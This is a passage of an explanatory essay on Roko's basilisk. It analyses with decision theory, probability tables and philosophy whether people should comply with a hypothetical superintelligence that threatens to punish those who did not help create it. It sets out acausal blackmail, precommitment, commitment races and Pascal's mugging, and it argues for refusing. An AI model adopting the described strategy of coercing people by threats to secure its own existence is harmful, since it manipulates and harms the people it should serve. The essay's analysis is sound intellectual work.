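Kavka thought that a perfectly rational and good person could not sincerely intend a pointless and terrible retaliation. To deter an attack, such a person might have to become worse, which he believed could be right if enough lives depended on it. A benevolent machine could make itself crueller only after it existed, when it would be too late to frighten anybody into creating it sooner.

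## Whether the person threatened should comply

Even if the machine could reach you and might have a reason to punish people who refuse to help, it doesn't follow that you should help it. A threat benefits the threatener only if the victim gives in, so whether anyone has a reason to threaten you depends partly on how you would respond.

### Refusing as a policy

A blackmailer who can tell in advance who will pay would write only to those people, because each letter brings in money. Writing to anyone else would earn her nothing, and carrying out the threat might leave her worse off. Once a letter has arrived, paying may be better for the recipient than refusing. But refusing is better as a general policy, because people who would refuse hardly ever get a letter.

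Yudkowsky took this view in his angry comment of July 2010, which LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* reproduces. He thought there was an obvious equilibrium in which you "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. If people ignore threats, a threatener gains nothing by making them, and if nobody makes threats, people lose nothing by being disposed to ignore them. Acausal trades benefit both sides, as ordinary contracts do, but the parties can only predict each other. Yudkowsky advised leaving even these trades to a Friendly AI. He thought it could also remove the motive for real blackmail by cancelling out whatever people did because of it.

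Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally within TDT. One difficulty is a second equilibrium, in which the threatener always punishes refusers and the victim always pays. Neither has a reason to change alone, because the victim would lose D instead of c by refusing, and the threatener would lose the payments by giving up threats. Each equilibrium relies on someone being willing to act at a loss when the time comes, the victim by accepting punishment in the first and the threatener by inflicting it in the second.

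The Basilisk argument assumes that a machine can carry out a threat because of what people expected of it, even when doing so leaves it worse off. If so, people should also be able to ignore a threat because of what the machine expects of them, even when that leaves them worse off. According to LessWrong's page, Yudkowsky thought a well-designed Alice, the earlier agent in the story of Alice and Bob, would precommit to resisting blackmail in this way. Roko's argument needs a reason why the machine could bind itself and Alice could not.

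### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who cannot back down. She has information that would incriminate both of you, and she has written a program that will publish it online, which would cost each of you $1,000,000. Once the program is running, the only way to stop it is for you to wire her $1,000 within 24 hours. She wants the money but not the publicity, so she starts the program only if she predicts that you will pay, and she is a perfect predictor. You have just received a letter from the program.

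CDT recommends paying because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. EDT also recommends paying because, once you have the letter, learning that you had paid would be much better news than learning that you had refused. The blackmailer knows that followers of both theories reason this way, so she can safely blackmail them. Before she made her prediction, they would gladly have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

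Under FDT, you compare what would follow from each answer your decision procedure could give.

1. The blackmailer worked out how your procedure responds to the letter.
2. If it produces "pay", she foresaw that and started the program, so you lose $1,000.
3. If it produces "refuse", she foresaw that and left the program alone, so you lose nothing.
4. You therefore refuse.

The third step is the odd one, because you have to imagine that you never got the letter you are holding. FDT allows this for the same reason that it recommends leaving the $1,000 when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent.

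If the blackmailer never makes a mistake, a refuser never gets a letter, and refusing costs nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore consider a blackmailer who, 0.09% of the time, wrongly expects a refuser to pay. People who would pay always get the letter and lose $1,000, while people who would refuse lose an average of $900, because they rarely get the letter but lose $1,000,000 when they do. FDT still recommends refusing, even though a refuser who gets the letter knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the program will soon publish the information.

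Refusing stops being the better policy when the error rate rises above 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which FDT pays, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. The authors presumably meant 0.11%, which makes the average loss $1,100.)

An agent that follows EDT will also pay when paying does it no good. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an AI that trades on the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly. If there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI won't pay, he sends it a message that asks for $100 million and explains this rule.

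Once the trader has the message, paying would be a sure sign that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. But paying cannot prevent a scandal. In millions of dollars, a trader that would pay loses an average of

0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2.

A trader that would refuse loses only the 0.6 million it expects to lose from scandals anyway. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. The Basilisk makes a different kind of threat, since it is supposed to spare people who helped. But the example shows that you can be relieved to learn that you complied even if you had no good reason to.

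### How closely threats have to follow predictions

In an illustrative example, the threatener demands $1,000 and threatens a harm of $1,000,000. People who would pay receive a threat 90% of the time, so they lose $900 on average. People who would refuse receive one only by mistake, and the threatener then carries it out.

| How often refusers receive a threat | Average loss for refusers | Average loss for payers | Better policy |
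|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 | $900 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $900 | Neither |
| 1% | $10,000 | $900 | Pay |

Let u be the chance that somebody who would pay receives a threat, and m the chance that somebody who would refuse receives one. Payers lose uc on average and refusers lose mD, so refusing is the better policy only if

m/u < c/D.

Here D is a thousand times c, so refusing is the better choice only if people who refuse receive threats less than a thousandth as often as people who comply. If D were a million times c, the threshold would be a millionth. A larger punishment therefore makes refusing harder to justify unless threats follow predictions more closely. Retellings that raise the Basilisk's punishment to eternal torment weaken this defence of refusing.

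In the illustration, people who are willing to pay lose nothing until a threatening letter arrives. The Basilisk sends no letter, so somebody who complies has to start working or giving money now, and loses c even if the machine never exists. Refusing is then better if mD is less than c, where m is the chance that a machine will exist and punish you even though you are someone who refuses. This is almost the same as the earlier comparison between pD and c, except that a logical decision theorist works out the probability by supposing that everyone who reasons as they do also refuses, which may leave the machine with less reason to punish anyone.

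The Basilisk also differs from a blackmailer who chooses her victims one at a time. If the machine has a single rule for everybody, your refusal will not protect you as long as enough other people comply to make the rule worthwhile. In the earlier model of its incentives, the machine gained 1,000 when someone helped and lost 1 when it punished someone, and half of all people foresaw the punishment. Even if nobody expected punishment from a harmless machine, punishing would not be worthwhile if fewer than about one in 500 of the people who foresaw it complied. So refusers protect one another, but one person's refusal makes little difference unless many others reason the same way.

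A machine that knew people well could make exceptions. It would gain nothing by threatening you if you would have refused whatever you expected, so it could spare you and save the resources needed to punish you. But if people could foresee these exceptions, more of them might become determined refusers, and the machine might keep to a single rule to prevent that. The argument for refusing is therefore weaker against the Basilisk than against an ordinary blackmailer.

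### Committing too late

Followers of CDT can partly protect themselves from blackmail, since CDT recommends binding yourself to refuse before a blackmailer makes her prediction. Soares and Fallenstein devised the retro-blackmail problem to show where this protection fails.

A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that will cost them both $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. He is cautious, so he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he has obtained the code but before he decides, the system can modify itself so that it would refuse. The researcher knows this and has to predict whether it will do so.

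The system would do better if it were one that modifies itself, because the researcher could tell from the original code that it would do so and would leave the virus alone. But if the system follows CDT, it reasons as follows.

1. The researcher makes his prediction from my old code, and nothing I do now can change that code.
2. If he predicts that I will pay, he will release the virus. I would then rather be free to pay $100 million than be bound to lose $150 million.
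3. If he predicts that I will refuse, he won't release the virus, and I don't need the modification.
4. So the modification never helps me and might cost me $50 million.

The system does not modify itself, and the researcher, who foresees this, releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a system certain of being blackmailed might even pay $49 million to avoid the modification. CDT's remedy works only against people who have not yet gathered the information they will use to predict you.

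Choosing a policy instead of a single act doesn't solve this by itself. An agent that used CDT to choose the best policy would refuse to pay in the ordinary case, but it would still pay a retro-blackmailer, because it would treat the behaviour predicted from its old code as independent of its decision. UDT avoids this by treating the predicted behaviour and the decision as outputs of the same procedure. An agent that followed UDT would accept the modification because the researcher's copy would accept it too.

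Even by CDT's standards, readers who have already heard the argument and taken it seriously still have time to commit to refusing. Some fear it is too late because they think their position is similar to that of the system, whose code the researcher already has when the system chooses. But the Basilisk does not exist yet and has no information about anybody. If it ever looks at records of their lives, those records will include what they do from now on. Under a logical decision theory, the timing matters even less, because an accurate predictor would have foreseen that they would end up refusing.

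Worrying about the machine does not count as complying, because worry does nothing to create it. Someone who has given money out of fear can still stop.

### Refusing with the letter in hand

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls FDT's advice about blackmail insane. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became known, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers rarely choose people who refuse. Schwarz objects that one has already chosen you: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT could be blackmailed. You are also certain that it will never happen again, so refusing cannot discourage future blackmailers.

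FDT would recommend refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer's mistakes were very rare. If ruin is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000, and she threatens everyone who would pay, refusers lose less on average than payers only if she threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If she threatened one in 100,000, refusers would lose $10 on average, and FDT would recommend paying. But this doesn't answer Schwarz's objection, because he could change the example so that the blackmailer is more reliable or demands $1,000.

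Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its view about the $1 from neutral premises. He also questions whether followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT, since this depends on whom you compare. Those who pay do much better among people who have already received the blackmailer's threat, but refusers may do better among everyone she might have threatened, because so few refusers are threatened. Schwarz accepts that the second comparison would matter to an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across many different problems, however those problems came about.

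A reader replied beneath his post that this ignores how often each situation occurs. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a follower of FDT never receives the threat, and if she predicts very well but not perfectly, FDT does worse less often than it does better. Another reader passed on a reply by the LessWrong user dxu, who argued that the "you" in the story might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. In that case, refusing keeps her from threatening the real you.

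The possibility that you are the predicted version isn't enough to support dxu's argument, though. Suppose the demand is $1,000 and the harm is $1,000,000, you think you are equally likely to be the predicted version or the real one, and you care what the real one loses. If you treat those odds as fixed, refusing has an expected loss of $500,000, while paying loses $1,000 either way. Refusing is better only if you are more than 99.9% sure that you are the predicted version. A logical decision theorist can reply that people who refuse almost never receive real letters, so if you are going to refuse, you are probably the predicted version. But this reply assumes that the odds depend on your decision, which Schwarz would dispute.

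Derek Parfit drew a distinction that supports Schwarz. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagined sharing a desert island with someone who carries out threats even when doing so is bad for both of them. This person has a bomb and forces Parfit to work by repeatedly threatening to blow up the island. Parfit thought it would be rational to become someone who ignores threats, because this would end his slavery if the other person could see that he had changed. But then the other person momentarily forgets that Parfit has changed and threatens to set off the bomb unless he hands over a coconut. Parfit ignores the threat, and they both die.

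Parfit thought that ignoring this threat was irrational, even though it had been rational to become someone who would ignore it. Parfit (2001) returned to the example in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* to dispute David Gauthier's view of rational dispositions. He accepted that others may see through a pretence, in which case it might be best really to be someone who ignores threats. But he denied that this would make it rational to act on the disposition.

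FDT does not separate whether a disposition is rational from whether the act it leads to is rational. Its followers judge an act by what would happen if their decision procedure produced it, so a rational disposition cannot lead to an irrational act. Philosophers have not settled whether this is an advantage, and the dispute is much the same as the one over the transparent boxes.

Someone who has only read about the Basilisk doesn't have to settle whether a threatened person should comply. Schwarz's objection concerns a person who has already received a threat from a blackmailer, and Parfit's concerns someone facing a man with a bomb. A reader of the Basilisk argument has received no demand, and the machine does not exist. The reader is more like the islander before the final threat. Parfit agreed that it was rational at that stage to become someone who ignores threats.

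### Threateners who ignore predictions

Some threateners make their threats regardless of whether the target would pay. Imagine a robber who stops everyone on a road, demands $1,000, and does $1,000,000 worth of harm to anyone who refuses. Travellers who would refuse meet him as often as travellers who would pay, so u and m are equal, and paying is better whenever c is less than D. FDT gives the same recommendation as CDT here, because no answer you could give would have prevented the threat.

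If you pay everyone who claims not to care whether you will give in, calculating threateners will start making the same claim, and some may even modify themselves to make it true. So before paying a threatener who seems indifferent, a follower of a logical decision theory would want to know whether he would have been indifferent anyway or became so because he knew that people pay indifferent threateners. In practice, it may be impossible to tell which is the case.

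A machine might also punish refusers regardless of whether the threat had ever worked, perhaps out of spite or because of a fault in its design. A policy of refusing would not protect anyone against such a machine. But Roko's argument gives no reason to expect one, because his machine punishes people in order to get their help. Anyone who fears the other kind needs a separate reason to think that it is likely, and that it would punish people who refused to help create it rather than people who helped.

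### Races to commit first

If threateners and victims can both commit themselves, each has a reason to commit first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes this as a difficulty for consequentialists, meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their options result from somebody's malicious behaviour. Such an agent gives in once it knows that the other side is committed to a threat, as followers of CDT do when they receive the mechanical blackmailer's letter. So it wants to commit to refusing before that happens, while anyone who wants to threaten it has a reason to commit first.

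The danger is that the threatener commits to punishing and the victim commits to refusing. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo warns in a post that committing too soon can be similarly disastrous. In a dispute over a threat, the threatener would carry out a punishment that does it no good, and the victim would suffer it for a refusal that had failed to deter the threatener.

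Nobody seems to have a complete solution to commitment races. In April 2025, a post called *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that superintelligences could avoid them. The original argument was that resisting acausal influence is easy if you don't simulate the other side until you have committed yourself. The author later reported a potentially fatal flaw, leaving only the claim that the method might keep a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

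In a race to commit first, you would have a large advantage over the Basilisk, because you can decide to refuse years before it exists. Defenders of the threat might reply that timing doesn't matter, because the machine's future commitment already affects anyone who can predict it. But that applies only to people who can predict it accurately. If you are mostly guessing about the machine, your refusal isn't a response to a real commitment by the machine, and it can't get you to comply by making one.

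Committing early to refuse is also less risky for you than for an agent with many possible partners, which might rule out worthwhile bargains by refusing too much. If you refuse the Basilisk, you give up only the chance to help a machine that punishes people for not helping. You can still trade, cooperate, and keep your promises. You can also still give money to research on existential risk for the reasons you had before you heard of the Basilisk, because that isn't giving in to a threat.

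### Whether people can keep to a refusal

Followers of FDT need no separate commitment because, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, they always act as they would have precommitted to act. People do not consistently follow FDT or any other decision theory. They differ in whether they pay blackmailers, and the same person may refuse one year and pay the next. People also cannot edit their own minds, as the system in the retro-blackmail problem could. So a sceptic might say that people cannot really precommit to refusing.

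People do manage to resist blackmail to some extent, by making promises in front of others, leaving decisions to someone more stubborn, or getting angry. Schwarz thinks a follower of CDT can resist in this last way. In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald cares only about the consequences of exposure, he will pay. If he has enough pride that he would rather let them both suffer than give in, refusing is his best choice even by CDT's standards. Stormy can foresee this, so she leaves him alone. In designing an agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would likewise keep CDT but make the agent care what happens to others.

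Someone who refuses an ordinary blackmailer out of pride may have to do so knowing that disaster is about to follow. Nobody faces such a moment with the Basilisk, because by the time it exists and could threaten you directly, you can no longer help to create it. You can refuse it by getting on with your life, which takes no unusual willpower or formal vow. A person who does nothing about the Basilisk this year has refused it this year, even if they later get frightened and start helping.

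A policy of refusal could still work if a few people gave in. The machine's reason to punish depends on how many of the people who foresee punishment comply because of it, and a few might not make the threat worthwhile. As the one-in-500 figures show, though, a few could be enough if help were very valuable to the machine, punishment took few resources, and people's predictions were very accurate. Since nobody can guarantee that everyone will refuse, the policy makes punishment less attractive to the machine without ruling it out.

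### Which theories recommend obeying the Basilisk

The answer depends on how the machine reasons as well as on how you do.

| | The machine follows CDT | The machine follows a logical decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| You follow CDT or EDT | Refuse, because it has no reason to punish past choices | Comply only if pD is greater than c |
| You follow a logical decision theory | Refuse, for the same reason | Comply only if mD is greater than c |

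No decision theory implies that you should obey merely because you can imagine the machine. The person most vulnerable to the threat is a follower of CDT or EDT who is already convinced that a machine with an unusual decision theory will exist and punish those who refuse. They treat p as given and compare two losses, as they would after receiving the mechanical blackmailer's letter.

Followers of a logical decision theory make a similar comparison, but they can use a lower probability, since the machine has less to gain from punishing if people like them refuse. How much lower depends on how many people reason as they do and how far the machine's decision depends on them. If the machine would punish refusers in any case, m is no lower than p, and a follower of FDT gets the same answer as everyone else. Complying also has another disadvantage for them, because if they would give in to this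 machine, other threateners have more reason to try the same.

The person threatened generally has more reason to refuse under a logical decision theory than under causal or evidential decision theory. Roko's argument works only if the machine considers how its choices affect what people expect, while people overlook how their own choices affect whether the machine has anything to gain by threatening them.

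## Small probabilities and an enormous punishment

You can doubt nearly every step of the Basilisk argument and still worry about it. A small chance of a terrible punishment may seem worse than the certain burden of complying, and if it doesn't, somebody can always imagine a worse punishment.

### The threshold

Let p be the chance that refusing brings a punishment that complying would avoid. The chance of a machine that would hurt you whatever you did doesn't count towards p. As before, complying has the higher expected value when pD is greater than c, so the threshold for p is c/D. If you would lose 100 units by complying and 1,000,000 by being punished, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. Someone who is 99.9% sure that the threat is nonsense could still have a p of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the threshold, so refusing would not be justified by this standard.

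The threshold falls as the punishment gets worse.

| Harm D | Complying (c = 100) does better if p is above |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

The person telling the story can move down the table without any new evidence about the machine, just by describing a longer or more painful punishment. For any p above zero, complying has the higher expected value once D is greater than c/p.

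### Ellsberg's critical risk

Daniel Ellsberg, then a young economist, used the same calculation to analyse blackmail half a century before Roko's post. He later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In a lecture in March 1959, he described a recent bank robbery in New York. A "little old lady" had put a glass of colourless liquid in front of a teller and threatened, in a note, to throw acid in his face. The teller gave her $3,420.

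In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, Casselman puts numbers on the teller's choice. Suppose he loses nothing if he resists and the woman backs down, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she throws the acid. He should comply only if the chance that she would throw it is above 20/100, or 1 in 5. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

He also applied the idea to nuclear war. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined the Soviet critical risk as the probability of an American attack that would make Soviet leaders indifferent between attacking first and waiting. If peace is worth W to them, striking first F, and being struck first S, the critical risk is

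(W − F)/(W − S).

For the Basilisk, refusing without being punished corresponds to peace and is worth 0. Complying corresponds to striking first and is worth −c. Being punished is worth −D, so the formula gives c/D.

Ellsberg thought a low critical risk was dangerous because Soviet leaders might then attack on a highly ambiguous warning. He wanted to raise that risk by making American forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so that Soviet leaders would gain less by striking first. Someone who accepts an enormous D also has a very low critical risk, and may feel compelled to act on very weak evidence.

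A blackmailer usually tries to make the threat seem likely as well as harmful. Ellsberg's printed lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), lists binding commitments and forfeits, like those Schelling described, among the ways to make a threat plausible. Threateners can also appear irrational, or leave the victim unsure what would be rational. The economist Tim Harford, in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), points out that a grandmother who robs banks has already shown that she is out of the ordinary. He adds that tellers had little to lose by handing over money that wasn't theirs, so c was low. The woman was later caught at a second robbery with tap water in her glass.

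The teller was probably mistaken about the acid, but he had seen a glass and a woman willing to rob a bank. Nobody has comparable evidence about the Basilisk, so the case for complying relies much more on D.

The cost of complying, c, may also be higher than it looks. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, giving in to a demand for $10,000 can cost far more than $10,000 if it encourages other people to make threats. Raising c from 100 to 1,000 would raise the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but making the punishment ten times worse would bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

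### Roko's figure of 1 in 500

RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes a December 2010 comment in which Roko regretted having learned of these ideas. He thought the probability of harm was small, but not very small: "More like 1/500 type numbers here".

If p were 1 in 500, complying would be better whenever the punishment was more than 500 times as bad as complying. But Roko didn't say what his figure referred to. It might have been the chance that a punishing machine would ever exist, the chance that it would punish him in particular, or the chance that such ideas would harm him in some other way. If he meant the chance that the machine would exist, and there was a 1 in 100 chance that it would then punish him for refusing, p would be 1 in 50,000, which is below the threshold in the example. He also didn't give a value for D or explain how he arrived at 1 in 500.

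RationalWiki also quotes an exchange from the original thread in which someone thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's machine. The reply, apparently from Roko, was that 10^50 lives were at stake, so the benefit of reducing existential risk could outweigh even those odds. One billionth of 10^50 is still 10^41. But these are other people's lives, so they don't count toward D, the harm to the person threatened. Saving them could be a reason to work on existential risk whether or not any machine punishes refusers.

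### Pascal's wager

The Conversation treats the Basilisk as a variation on Pascal's wager. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes the familiar form of that wager, in which believers receive eternal bliss and unbelievers burn forever if God exists, and believers have wasted many hours on prayer and church services if he doesn't. The stakes are infinite and the wasted time is finite, so any probability above zero that God exists is enough reason to believe.

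Both arguments call for a definite sacrifice now because of something terrible that might happen later. But as RationalWiki notes, the punishment in Roko's version seems to be very large rather than infinite, so the probability still matters. Roko also offered helpers no equivalent of heaven beyond being spared, and he asked much more of them than churchgoing, since donors had to give away all their disposable income. And God does not need worshippers to exist, whereas Roko's machine is supposed to exist sooner because people help it.

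Retellings that involve eternal torment are closer to Pascal's wager, but making D infinite undermines the calculation. Suppose complying leaves you with a one-in-a-trillion chance of eternal torment, perhaps because you didn't give quite enough. Complying and refusing then both have an infinite expected loss, so you can't use expected value to decide which is worse. The philosopher Alan Hájek raised a similar difficulty for Pascal's wager. Tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has the same infinite expected value as believing, because half of infinity is still infinity.

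### Pascal's mugging

In 2007, Yudkowsky named a finite-stakes version of Pascal's wager "Pascal's mugging". In Nick Bostrom's 2009 retelling, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with more than it contains. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward. When he offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, Pascal hands over the wallet. The mugger can increase the promised reward faster than Pascal is willing to lower his estimate of the probability that the mugger will deliver it.

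The Basilisk argument becomes a mugging when its defender answers every doubt by increasing D. A person who gives in to this kind of reasoning could lose everything they own to a series of muggers who need no evidence.

Some LessWrong users think the comparison is unfair. They say we have no reason to believe that a mugger has magical powers, but many people expect somebody to build a superintelligence, and it might well want help in coming to exist. This is a good reason to give the Basilisk a higher probability than the mugger. But p also depends on how likely a superintelligence would be to punish people for not having helped.

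In another respect, the mugger has the stronger case, because he stands in front of Pascal and says what he wants, while the Basilisk sends no message.

### Rival machines

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish people for worshipping the wrong one. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky made a similar point in the original discussion, saying that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI opposed to Roko's.

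Let q be the chance that complying brings a punishment that refusing would avoid, and suppose this punishment is also D. The expected value of complying is then −c − qD, and the expected value of refusing is −pD. Complying does better only if

(p − q)D > c.

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, with c at 100 and D at 1,000,000 as before.

| Chance q of punishment for helping | (p − q)D | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
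| 0 | 1,000 | Comply |
| 0.0005 | 500 | Comply |
| 0.0009 | 100 | Neither |
| 0.00095 | 50 | Refuse |
| 0.0012 | −200 | Refuse |

Raising D now favours complying only if p is greater than q, in which case a large enough punishment still makes complying better. If q is greater, a worse punishment makes complying even worse. With a D of 1,000,000,000, you would need to know the difference between p and q to within about one in ten million. It is hard to see how anybody could estimate the behaviour of hypothetical machines that precisely, and you might not even know whether p or q is larger.

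Rivals to the Basilisk are easy to invent. RationalWiki mentions AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which hates humanity for having created it and tortures the last five survivors. If you expected a machine like AM, you would do better to oppose its creation. In a 2018 role-playing book, a character plans to build a Basilisk that tortures its creators and leaves its opponents alone.

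RationalWiki also applies the objection to the Basilisk itself. The Basilisk could not prove that it wasn't inside a simulation run by a more powerful AI, which might be testing whether it would torture people. A machine that took this possibility seriously would have a reason not to punish anyone, which would lower p.

Defenders of the threat can reply that the rivals are less plausible. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if you exist, so many possible machines would want people to help create them. Few would resent being created, as AM does. This is a reasonable argument against treating every imaginable machine as equally likely. But a machine that wants to exist also has a reason to discourage people from helping its competitors. If only one superintelligence can dominate the world, helping one makes the others less likely, and any of the others could threaten people for helping a competitor.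 Defenders still have to explain why the Basilisk's threat is more likely than these.

Another reply is that the Basilisk is more likely than its opposites because more people have thought of it. A punishment can influence only people who foresee it, so a machine has more to gain from a threat that many people know about than from an unknown one. If two machines were otherwise alike, this might be a reason to expect the one with the more familiar threat.

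An idea's fame is weak evidence about which machine people will build. That depends on what engineers try to do and what goes wrong, and few engineers are likely to choose a design because a thought experiment made it well known. A popular idea can also be inaccurate. If a million people heard the same story from a handful of articles, their familiarity with it would not be a million separate pieces of evidence about how a superintelligence behaves.

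Philosophers of religion have a version of this dispute. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* (2020) argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring all but one religion when they consider Pascal's wager. A Jewish, a Christian and a Muslim Pascal could then each consider only his own faith. The argument might excuse someone who has heard only of the Basilisk for overlooking its rivals, but it would not make those rivals any less likely. People who had heard different stories would also serve different machines.

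Roko himself seems to have come to accept the objection. According to RationalWiki, which cites a tweet, he compared the Basilisk to Pascal's wager in 2020 and argued that it fails for the same "many gods" reason. The article doesn't quote him, so it is unclear whether he thought the threats cancelled out exactly or only that nobody could tell which one to obey.

### Multiplying the premises

The Basilisk argument also needs several premises to all be true, including that the machine will exist, can reach you, and will have a reason to punish you. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their separate probabilities. With eight premises at 50% each, that is 1 in 256. At 10% each, it is 1 in 100 million.

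| Probability of each of eight premises | Probability of all eight | Complying (c = 100) does better if D is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | about 232 |
| 50% | 1 in 256 | 25,600 |
| 30% | about 1 in 15,000 | about 1.5 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 10 billion |

A person can therefore find every premise fairly plausible and still think the conclusion is very unlikely. RationalWiki lists about a dozen assumptions and rightly reminds worried readers that extra conditions make a story more compelling but less probable. It goes too far in concluding that a more convincing story must be less likely, because good evidence can make a story both more convincing and more likely.

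Multiplication can also make p look too low. Two premises at 50% each have a joint probability of 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they are always true or false together. Judging each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true corrects for this. The estimate also has to include any other routes to the same result. Rebuilding the dead isn't a necessary step, for instance, since you might live to see the machine.

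If only one superintelligence can dominate the world, the probabilities that each candidate will do so can't add up to more than 1. Someone who can describe 10,000 equally plausible candidates can't give any of them a probability above 1 in 10,000. RationalWiki's editors think people break this rule when they imagine frightening possibilities, because they give each one a little too much probability.

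None of this defeats an argument in which D can be arbitrarily large. Adding a ninth premise with a probability of 10% makes p ten times smaller, but making D ten times larger cancels this out. Even at RationalWiki's suggested cut-off of 1 in 10^30, complying would be better if c is 100 and D is above 10^32.

This would change if p fell quickly enough as D rose. If a punishment ten times as bad were a twentieth as likely, pD would halve with each tenfold increase in D, and exaggerating the threat would weaken it. There is some reason to expect p to fall, since a longer punishment would take more of the machine's resources and a smaller one might frighten people just as much. But no general rule guarantees that p will fall fast enough. If a punishment ten times as bad were a fifth as likely, pD would double.

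The economist Robin Hanson suggested such a rule for Pascal's mugging. He thought that if somebody claims you can affect a vast number of lives, you should regard this as unlikely roughly in proportion to that number, because very few people could ever be in such a position. His rule gives less protection here, because D can grow while the number of people affected stays the same. A threat to hurt one person for a trillion years doesn't give that person unusual influence over others.

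### Limiting the stakes

A bounded utility function stops D from growing forever by limiting how bad any outcome can be. If no loss can exceed 1,000,000, then with c at 100 the threshold never falls below 1 in 10,000. Someone who gave each of the eight premises a 10% probability would refuse, however terrible the punishment. But someone who gave each of them 50% would still comply once D was high enough, so a bound alone does not refute the threat.

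The drawback is that very bad outcomes near the limit become almost equally bad. Suppose a thousand years of torture counts as a loss of 999,000 and a million years as a loss of 999,999. You would then prefer a 99.8% chance of a million years, with a 0.2% chance of no torture, to a thousand years for certain, because the expected loss is about 998,000 instead of 999,000. Most people would probably find that choice absurd.

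### Ignoring tiny probabilities

You could instead treat any probability below some level as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which he thought was about the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within the next day. He argued that since people don't worry about that possibility, they shouldn't worry about anything less likely.

Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and whether a danger falls below it may depend on how you describe the danger. A danger with a probability of 1 in 5,000 is above Buffon's limit, but if you divide it into ten equally likely versions, each has a probability of 1 in 50,000 and you would ignore them all. The rule also discourages sensible precautions. Your chance of dying in a car crash on a short drive is far below 1 in 10,000, but a seat belt is still worth wearing because it takes little effort and protects you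 on thousands of journeys.

### Distrusting your own estimates

Another response is to doubt your estimate of p. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take expected-value estimates literally when the evidence behind them is weak. The weaker the evidence, the more they should adjust the estimate towards what they would have expected before calculating it. An argument about how an imaginary machine would reason is very weak evidence of how any real one will behave, so a large value of pD would hardly change what you should do.

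This approach might lead you to dismiss a real danger that you discovered through unfamiliar reasoning. It also requires you to have a reasonable expectation to return to, so it would not reassure someone who already thinks that superintelligences will probably threaten people.

Simply being uncertain about p doesn't help. Suppose you think p is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million. The average is about 1 in 200, because the higher figure contributes almost all of it. That is fifty times the threshold of 1 in 10,000.

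This kind of uncertainty often makes people more cautious. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found that when probabilities are highly ambiguous, many people deliberately act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, even though they don't expect the worst. Someone who reasoned this way about the Basilisk would be more inclined to comply because they distrusted their estimate.

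An extreme form of caution is to ignore probabilities and choose the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad, a rule known as minimax. Its advice depends on which machines you happen to consider. If you consider only the Basilisk, the worst result of complying is −c and the worst result of refusing is −D, so you comply however unlikely the threat is. If you add a rival that punishes helpers, the worst result of complying becomes −c − D, while the worst result of refusing is still −D, so you refuse.

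Distrust is more useful when you apply it to q as well as p. If you have no idea which is larger, and treat errors in either direction as equally likely, the difference between p and q averages zero. Complying then has no expected benefit, however large D is, and you would still lose c. A defender of the threat can correctly object that not knowing which probability is larger doesn't prove they are equal, but the defender is asking for a sacrifice and needs some evidence that p is larger.

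## Why the argument feels coercive

Someone can think the Basilisk is very unlikely and that refusing is the better policy, and still feel pressure to obey. Whether they are really being coerced depends on what coercion is, a question philosophers were discussing long before Roko's post.

### Whether it is coercion

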